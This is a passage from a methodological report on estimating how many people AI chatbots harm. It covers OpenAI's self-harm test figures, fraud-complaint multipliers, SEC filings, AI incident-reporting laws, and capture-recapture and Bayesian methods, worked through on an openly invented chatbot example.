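The failure rates are the weakest part of the estimate. They come from tests for which OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A model that fails in 60% of the hardest conversations may fail in a much smaller share of ordinary ones. If the true rates were a tenth of those in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

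The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, because it used real conversations. Ash failed to offer crisis resources in 0.56% to 3.75% of conversations with a user at risk, depending on the denominator. At those rates, 12 million conversations would include about 67,000 to 450,000 failures. Ash is a specialised product with an extra safety classifier, and the auditors used a narrower definition of failure, so a general chatbot would probably do worse. Still, the plausible total for 2025 ranges from tens of thousands to several million. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate their uncertainty with a range of half to double the estimate, which is much too narrow. Under their own rules, analysts should give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and 67,000 to 4 million already spans a factor of 60.

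The 0.15% figure introduces further errors in both directions. It is a share of users, so someone who has three relevant conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that continues into a second week counts twice. It covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the question also includes self-harm and vaguer suicidal thoughts. OpenAI published it in October 2025 for ChatGPT alone, but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every chatbot since January 2024.

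The trend is more reliable than the totals, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out. But the tests may not exaggerate every model's failures equally. The assumed failure rate falls by 87%, from 60% to 8%. When clinicians rated responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide for OpenAI, they found only 52% fewer bad answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If the failure rate had fallen by 52% in August 2025 and then stayed there, yearly failures would have roughly doubled, and December 2025 would have had more than three times as many failures per week as January 2024. Failures would still have grown more slowly than exposure, so the conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation is more reliable than any of the counts.

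To calculate the press's reporting fraction, an analyst would need the number of people who harmed themselves because of a chatbot, and none of these figures provides it. Dividing the three cases in the OECD's monitor by 4 million would not give the fraction, because the three cases are injuries and the 4 million are failed responses.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach people who never complained, sued or spoke to a journalist. They work well for common experiences. For example, Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. A company could use such a figure to estimate exposure.

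Surveys work badly for rare harms, for the same reason that a judge model's flags do. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users, of whom 10 have received dangerous medication advice. All 10 say so, but 1% of the others also say yes, because they misremember, misunderstand the question or click the wrong box. The survey then gets about 110 positive answers, of which about 100 are wrong, and makes the harm look about 11 times as common as it is.

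The wrong answers distort the reporting fraction too. If 2 of the 10 harmed users had complained and none of the 100 others had, the company would estimate a reporting fraction of 1.8% instead of 20%, and a multiplier of 55 instead of 5. The company can reduce this problem by asking everyone who says yes for the conversation and having clinicians check it. But even a carefully worded survey can't find users who don't know their advice was wrong.

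Fraud is common enough for surveys to measure, and researchers have used them to find out who complains. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, and this share hardly changed between the surveys. Most went to a business involved in the sale:

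| Where victims complained | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Bank, card company or other payment service | about 12% |
| Better Business Bureau (a private complaints body) | just over 2% |
| Any government body | under 3% |
| State or federal authorities | under 1% |

At least ten times as many victims complained to the seller as to the government. If AI users behave similarly, estimating total harms from complaints to a regulator will require a far larger multiplier than estimating them from complaints to the company.

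Complaint rates varied even more by type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief victims complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. Estimating the number of victims from complaints therefore means multiplying by about 5 for debt relief and by more than 100 for weight-loss products. Someone who fails to lose weight may blame herself instead of the product, much as an AI user who feels worse after a wrong dose may blame her illness.

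Mengesha and colleagues used Anderson's average to estimate how many Americans lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos, images or voices. The FBI's internet-crime centre received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with deepfakes. Since 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, the researchers multiplied the number of complaints by about 20 to get an estimate of 1.24 million victims.

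This multiplier could be wrong by a lot. The 4.8% covers complaints to any government body or Better Business Bureau, and the FBI's centre is only one of these. Fewer than 1% of victims complained to state or federal authorities, which would put the multiplier above 100 and the number of victims above 6 million. But the average reported loss was about $117,000, and people seem to report large losses more often, which would lower the multiplier. It is also unclear how many of the scams used AI. Only about 4,400 of the FBI's investment-fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and multiplying those by 20 gives 88,000.

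Instead of relying on a survey, investigators can sometimes get a list of everyone affected from the company's own records. Raval (2016), in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?*, used victim lists from four American law-enforcement cases. Complaints were "several orders of magnitude" below the number of victims, a much bigger gap than Anderson's surveys suggest. One likely reason is that the lists include people who never realised they had been cheated and so would not identify themselves as victims in a survey.

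The victim lists also reversed one conclusion about who complains. In a database of millions of American consumer complaints, areas that were more than 75% black had a complaint rate 25% higher than areas that were less than 5% black, after Raval adjusted for income, education and other differences. But in the four cases with victim lists, victims in heavily black areas were much less likely to complain. Fraud is probably more common in those areas, which would explain why they produce more complaints overall. An AI company that compared complaints per user across groups could likewise mistake its most harmed users for the ones most willing to complain.

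Multipliers from old surveys also go out of date. Grosz and Raval (2024) found that the FTC's easier complaint form raised complaints by 28%, which would cut a multiplier of 20 to about 16 if the amount of fraud stayed the same. The additional complaints were more often about scams that are less likely to cost people money, so the multipliers for different types of fraud would have changed by different amounts.

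### Company filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. An event is important, or *material*, if a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. This test is financial, so an injury that costs a very large company little may not be material.

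In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings for the following 12 months to see how often the incidents appeared. The filings described the specific incident in 4 cases (1.3%) and a related legal consequence in another 3. In 278 cases, they contained only general language about the technology or the type of harm. To test their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure and found no missed disclosures.

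The disclosed incidents tended to involve large sums or formal legal action. They included incidents with reported costs of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 with limited harm. These numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one to see whether companies had warned investors about that kind of harm. In half the cases, the company didn't mention that type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies reported the specific incident in fewer than 2% of cases, close to Chincholikar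 and Chawla's result.

The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in companies' risk lists fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because companies added AI risks to those lists after ChatGPT's release. An analyst can't tell from a general warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers whether it gave a dangerous one, so the improvement adds almost nothing to the count of harm cases.

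Both studies start from incidents that were already public, so filings presumably contain an even smaller share of all incidents. Multiplying a count from filings by about 77 (307 divided by 4) would only recover the number of incidents in the database, which is itself incomplete. Filings also leave out private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. An analyst can use filings to confirm a case or find the cost of a settlement, but a filing that mentions no incidents is not evidence that a product is safe.

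### Reporting laws

A legal duty to report could produce much better data, but existing AI laws cover few of the harms users experience. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving AI systems the act classifies as "high-risk". The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The August 2026 start date often given in earlier articles is therefore outdated, and companies are unlikely to file many Article 73 reports before the high-risk duties begin.

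The postponement concerns high-risk systems. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities that receive reports under the two articles don't have to combine or publish them. The definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

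California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force but narrower. It applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which has a similar scope, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires public disclosure of incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI.

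Rules for particular products can work better. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, including those in which an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. Several companies may report the same crash, and the mileage for 2025 is partly extrapolated. These figures are still far stronger than any for chatbots, because the law specifies which crashes count and a crashed car is hard to overlook.

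An analyst using mandatory reports should compare them with the number of cases she expects the law to cover, rather than with all harm cases. If a law covers only hospital stays, for example, she should compare the reports with expected hospital stays. She also can't assume that companies obey the law. In the American inspectors' study, hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 events they were required to report. Wei and Heim examine both voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds in other industries. A voluntary channel could collect some of the cases that fall below a mandatory threshold.

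The company behind the invented chatbot would probably not have to report any of its 2,000 harm cases under the California law, because bad advice to individual users is not the kind of catastrophe the law covers. The public would still be able to find only the 30 cases that reached the press or the courts.

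## Combining the estimates and stating the uncertainty

The invented chatbot's records contain 182 different harm cases for the quarter. The three-channel models give a total of 432 if the channels are independent and 1,144 if every pair is linked, while the audit gives about 2,000. The 182 is a minimum, so it is consistent with any of these totals. But the totals conflict, and the company shouldn't average them until it knows why.

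Averaging makes sense when errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. Parsons, Niu and Bao (2020) point out in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for combining multiple data sources* that an earlier study assumed this when it took the median of several conflicting estimates. With complaint channels, most of the likely errors make the total too low, so averaging doesn't cancel them out.

### Diagnosing the disagreement

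Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the audit and the estimate from complaints and poison-centre reports. Those two sources alone gave an estimated total of 600 cases, with a rough interval of 318 to 816. Even if the true total were 816, the top of that interval, an audit of 20,000 transcripts would find 20 or more cases only about once in 3,000 tries.

The clinicians may have applied the definition more loosely in the audit. A total of 600 corresponds to only 6 cases in the sample, so this would explain the whole gap only if 14 of the 20 audited cases were wrong. The company can test this easily by asking new clinicians to judge the 20 transcripts, mixed with some from the complaint log and some harmless ones. It should also check that the lists and the audit cover the same countries and the same three months.

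If the audited cases are valid, the most likely explanation is dependence between the lists. A total of 2,000 cases requires the odds ratio of about 4.2 calculated earlier (1,832 cases on neither list, divided by the 432 expected if the lists were independent). The required odds ratio ranges from 2.4 to 6.8 over the audit's 95% interval of 1,200 to 3,100 cases.

A group of users who never report anywhere can produce this apparently strong link even if the channels don't affect each other. Suppose that in 1,400 of the 2,000 cases the user doesn't notice the error or doesn't blame the chatbot. Suppose also that 20% of the other 600 cases lead to a complaint and, independently, 10% lead to a poison-centre report. That gives 120 complaints, 60 reports and 12 cases on both lists, the same numbers the company found. In this example, 30% of harmed users notice the error and blame the chatbot, the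 same share as in the earlier guesses.

The match with those guesses proves little, but the company can test the explanation. If it is right, about 14 of the 20 audited users still don't know that the advice was dangerous. The company should warn the audited users anyway, and it can ask them what they had noticed.

Users who never report only partly explain why cases in the press and court records are also more likely to appear in complaints and poison-centre reports. If there are 2,000 cases in total, the odds ratio is 11.5 between the press and court records and complaints, and 13.4 between the press and court records and poison-centre reports. Among the 600 cases that users might report, the ratios are still 2.9 and 3.6, perhaps because severe cases are more likely to reach every channel.

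Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that lists can't give a reliable total when many cases have almost no chance of being recorded. They propose estimating only the number of cases whose chance of being recorded exceeds some threshold. The 600 is best read similarly, as a rough count of the harm cases that had a real chance of being reported, so averaging it with the 2,000 would combine estimates of two different quantities.

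### Using only limits

The most cautious way to combine sources is to use each one to set a minimum or a maximum. The confirmed cases give a minimum of 182, and the audit gives a range of 1,200 to 3,100. Assumptions about dependence between channels can add limits. Sun and colleagues show that if an analyst can limit the odds ratio for several pairs of channels, each pair gives a range for the total, and the true total must lie in all of them.

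However, a narrow overlap between ranges can be mistaken for a precise estimate. The earlier range of 600 to 1,464, which assumed an odds ratio between 1 and 3, overlaps with the audit's range only from 1,200 to 1,464. This overlap is narrow because the two sources barely agree.

Limits that seem generous can also be wrong. If the company assumed that no pair of lists had an odds ratio above 5, the poison-centre and press lists would cap the total at 82 + 5 × 143 = 797, but the audit almost rules out a total that low. When ranges barely overlap, the analyst should question the assumptions behind them before reporting the overlap.

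### Weighting by design

A company with a random sample can instead weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. The anchor-stream estimate of 2,020 came from counting each checked complaint once and each audited case without a complaint 100 times. This estimate doesn't use the capture-recapture totals, but they still help identify who doesn't report.

The weights come from the sampling plan, so the company doesn't have to guess how unrepresentative the complaints are. The clinicians' errors still affect the estimate, and the company may know their error rates only roughly. To account for this, Ge and colleagues repeat the calculation many times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the validation data support. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty about the error rates as well as random variation in the sample.

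This is the best of the three approaches for a company that can audit its own transcripts. Outsiders usually have no random sample, so they have to rely on limits or a model of the bias.

### Giving each source a bias term

Researchers who estimate HIV infections have long had to combine partial and unrepresentative sources. *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2014) recommends Bayesian models partly because analysts can easily add terms for the bias in each source. A source that is biased for one estimate can still be sound for another. *A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations* (2018), a study of hepatitis C in New York City, gives the example of a drug treatment clinic. Analysts can use data on its patients to estimate what share of New Yorkers who inject drugs are infected, though not how many New Yorkers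 inject drugs.

In simplified form, the model that Parsons and colleagues use is

log(estimate from a source) = log(true total) + bias + chance error.

The analyst states in advance where the bias is probably centred and how far it could be from there. A bias of −0.69, for example, means that the source finds half of the true total. The model corrects each estimate for its expected bias and then takes a weighted average of the logarithms, with the weights

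w = 1 / (s² + t²),

where s is the standard error from chance and t is the analyst's uncertainty about the bias.

For the invented chatbot, s² is about 0.05 for the audit's 2,000 and 0.06 for the 600 from complaints and poison-centre reports. If the analyst treats the audit as unbiased, the combined total depends on what she assumes about the 600:

| Assumption about the 600 | Combined total | 95% interval |
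|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1,160 | 840 to 1,600 |
| Up to seven times too high or too low | 1,900 | 1,230 to 2,910 |
| Half the true total, give or take 20% | 1,620 | 1,160 to 2,260 |
| 30% of the true total, give or take 20% | 2,000 | 1,430 to 2,800 |

Every row uses the same data. Treating the 600 as unbiased gives a total outside the intervals of both sources. Allowing for a sevenfold bias gives the 600 so little weight that the result is close to the audit alone. The last interval is narrower than the audit's own, but only because the analyst claimed to know the bias within 20%. She would need evidence for that, such as a survey of how many audited users had noticed the error.

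Even a vague prior can affect the estimate when harm is rare. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulated rare outcomes and found that a relatively uninformative prior made prevalence estimates too high in small samples. Suppose an audit of 5,000 transcripts finds no cases of harm. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a median estimate of about 280 cases in 2,000,000 conversations. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 90.

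Some statisticians accept this dependence on the prior. *Estimation of Population Size with Heterogeneous Catchability and Behavioural Dependence* (2021) uses a three-list model whose parameters the data can't determine, and argues that such a model can still be informative when combined with prior knowledge. That is reasonable as long as readers can see how much the estimate changes under other priors.

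Parsons and colleagues' study shows how much a single assumption can matter. They used two methods to estimate how many people inject drugs in 27 Ukrainian cities. One divides the number of people who use a service, such as a treatment programme, by the share of surveyed drug users who say they use it. The other uses a survey of the general public about how many drug users they know. In the fitted model, estimates from the public survey were about 3.4 times as high as those from the first method.

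Parsons and colleagues could estimate this ratio from the data, but they could not tell which method was closer to the truth. They therefore assumed that the two biases were equal and opposite, to avoid favouring either method. Their reported totals would have been roughly 1.8 times as high if the public survey had been right, and about 46% lower if the service-based method had been right.

### Why more biased data don't help

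Collecting more data reduces chance error but not bias. Suppose the company pooled complaints and poison-centre reports from 100 identical quarters, cutting s² from 0.06 to 0.0006. If the analyst allows for a sevenfold bias, the weight of these data rises only from 0.94 to 1, compared with 20 for the audit, and the total barely changes. If she assumes they are unbiased, their weight rises to 1,667, far exceeding the audit's. The combined total is then about 610, with an interval of 580 to 640, which would make her almost certain of a wrong answer.

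The simulations by Ge and colleagues start from a similar situation. In them, 50% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have symptoms, and 80% of people with symptoms and 10% of people without them get tested voluntarily. If 10% of the population is infected, about 23% of the people tested will be infected, whether the population is 200 or 10,000.

### Simulating a total with a minimum

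Without an audit, the company could still simulate its uncertainty about the total. Mengesha and colleagues use a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values and extends further above the middle than below it. The analyst chooses a central estimate and an uncertainty factor u, so that 95% of the values lie between the estimate divided by u and the estimate times u. Totals below the number of confirmed cases are impossible, so the simulation excludes them.

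For the invented chatbot without its audit, take a central estimate of 600 and an uncertainty factor of 5:

1. Draw a random number Z from the standard normal distribution.
2. Calculate a possible total, 600 × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(5) / 1.96 ≈ 0.82.
3. Discard the total if it is below 182.
4. Repeat until 100,000 totals remain, then sort them and read off the median and the middle 95%.

About 7% of the draws fall below 182. Discarding them raises the median from 600 to about 650 and changes the 95% interval from 120–3,000 to about 210–3,080. The confirmed cases therefore improve the lower end of the range but provide almost no information about the upper end. With the audit's estimate and interval, almost no draws would fall below 182, so applying the minimum would make no difference.

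The simulation can't show whether 5 was the right factor. Mengesha and colleagues likewise leave this choice to the analyst's judgement.

### Level and trend

Bias matters less when the company only wants to know whether harm is rising. If the clinicians recognise 80% of harm cases in both quarters, a rise from 2,000 to 2,200 cases looks like a rise from 1,600 to 1,760, which is also 10%. But if better training raises recognition to 100% in the second quarter, the estimates rise by 38%, from 1,600 to 2,200.

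A stable bias cancels out of a ratio only if it multiplies the true number, but false flags add to it. If harm cases doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the same judge model, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995, would flag about 13,600 conversations instead of 11,800, an increase of only 15%.

Changing data sources can also create a false trend. The public survey in the Ukrainian study covered only 2008. When Parsons and colleagues removed the bias term from their model, the number of drug users in most cities appeared to fall by more than half between 2007 and 2009.

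The shipwreck data that Zens and Sigman analysed have a similar problem. Until 2017 the database team relied mainly on the media and reports from its agency's Italian office. Later it added dedicated staff, used more reports from charities and other international organisations, and began receiving reports from Libya. Average deaths per recorded incident fell from almost 20 in 2014 to fewer than 5 in 2025, and better recording of small incidents could explain some of that fall.

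When a company changes its definition, clinicians or judge model, it should run the old and new methods on the same transcripts for at least one quarter. It can then adjust the earlier figures instead of mistaking the effect of the new method for a trend.

Mengesha and colleagues simulate trends as well as totals. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, they estimate a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose. They couldn't classify the remaining 31.6%. But the simulation draws the errors for 2024 and 2025 independently, so an error common to both years, such as a test that exaggerates failures, can't cancel out as Mengesha and colleagues argue it does in reality. Drawing shared errors once and applying them to both years would be better.

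### What a published estimate should state

Health researchers have a good model for reporting such estimates. Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*, set out an 18-item checklist known as GATHER, from a working group convened by the World Health Organization. WHO's *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*, the checklist's current web page, also suggests it as a guide for health estimates outside its formal scope. Adapted to AI harms, it would require a publisher to state:

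- **The definition, unit and period.** Zens and Sigman are unusually exact here. They say that their figure for missing deaths means deaths that one particular database has not documented.
- **The exposure.** If nobody has measured it, the publisher should say so and name the denominator used instead.
- **The sources.** Readers need the number of cases from each source and the overlaps between them, after the removal of duplicates.
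- **The error rates** of the clinicians or judge model, and the kind of transcripts used to measure them.
- **The assumptions**, including which kinds of uncertainty the interval leaves out.
- **The range under other assumptions.**
- **Who held the data and who paid for the work.** If the data are confidential, GATHER asks for the name of the institution that controls them.
- **The reasons for any change** from an earlier estimate.

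The range should come from varying several assumptions together, because errors can offset each other. *The Exact Hypergeometric Posterior Method for Accurate Inference of Population Size* does this for animal counts, showing how the width of the interval changes when animals lose their marks and marked animals are easier to catch. For the chatbot, the equivalents are missed matches and positive dependence. If the analysts had missed half of the matches between complaints and poison-centre reports, the corrected total would be 300 instead of 600. With an odds ratio of 4 alone, it would be 1,896. With both problems, it would be 732, which is misleadingly close to the original 600.

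Following the checklist gives an informed reader enough information to judge an estimate's quality, but Stevens and colleagues warn that it doesn't make the estimate good. *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* has since turned the checklist into a tool that scores each item as low, intermediate or high. Such a score would be useful for estimates of AI harms too, as long as readers don't take good documentation to mean that an estimate is correct.

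### A sample statement

For the invented chatbot, the company could publish this:

> The chatbot had 2,000,000 conversations this quarter, and we estimate that about 2,000 of them (1 in 1,000) contained medication advice that clinicians judged dangerous under our published definition. We have not measured injuries. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 conversations, in which clinicians found 20 harm cases. The 95% interval of 1,200 to 3,100 covers chance in the sample, but not clinicians' errors or conversations that users deleted. If clinicians recognise only 80% of harm cases, the total is about 2,500. If they wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 10,000, it is about 1,800. We have also confirmed 182 different cases from complaints (120), a poison centre (60), and press and court records (30). Complaints share 12 cases with each of the other two lists, which share 8 with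 each other, and 4 cases are on all three. Estimates from these overlaps range from 432 to 1,144. We think they are too low because many users don't notice the error, and we have not averaged them with the sample estimate. We can't give a rate for conversations about medication because we don't know how many there were. We paid for this work and hold the transcripts and complaints, which no outside evaluator has checked.

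### When to give no number

Sometimes the right decision is not to publish a total. Without the audit, the company behind the invented chatbot could report that there were at least 182 harm cases. If it can argue that complaints and poison-centre reports are positively dependent, it could add that the total is probably higher than 600. It would have no good basis for an upper limit.

An analyst should also decline to give a total if equally defensible assumptions produce totals so far apart that they would lead to different decisions. Mengesha and colleagues set the limit at a hundredfold range, but a tenfold range may already be too wide for someone deciding whether to withdraw a product. The same applies if the only evidence is a judge model's flag rate and nobody knows how many of the flags are false.

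Trends can be just as uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were increasing, and concluded that the trend could not be classified. In the reports they used, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two yearly periods, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisation's size was unknown in 892 of those 1,300 breaches, and no source recorded which attacks had used AI.

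An analyst who declines to give a total should still publish the confirmed minimum, explain what information is missing and name the organisation that has it. Otherwise, readers may take the lack of an estimate to mean there is little harm.
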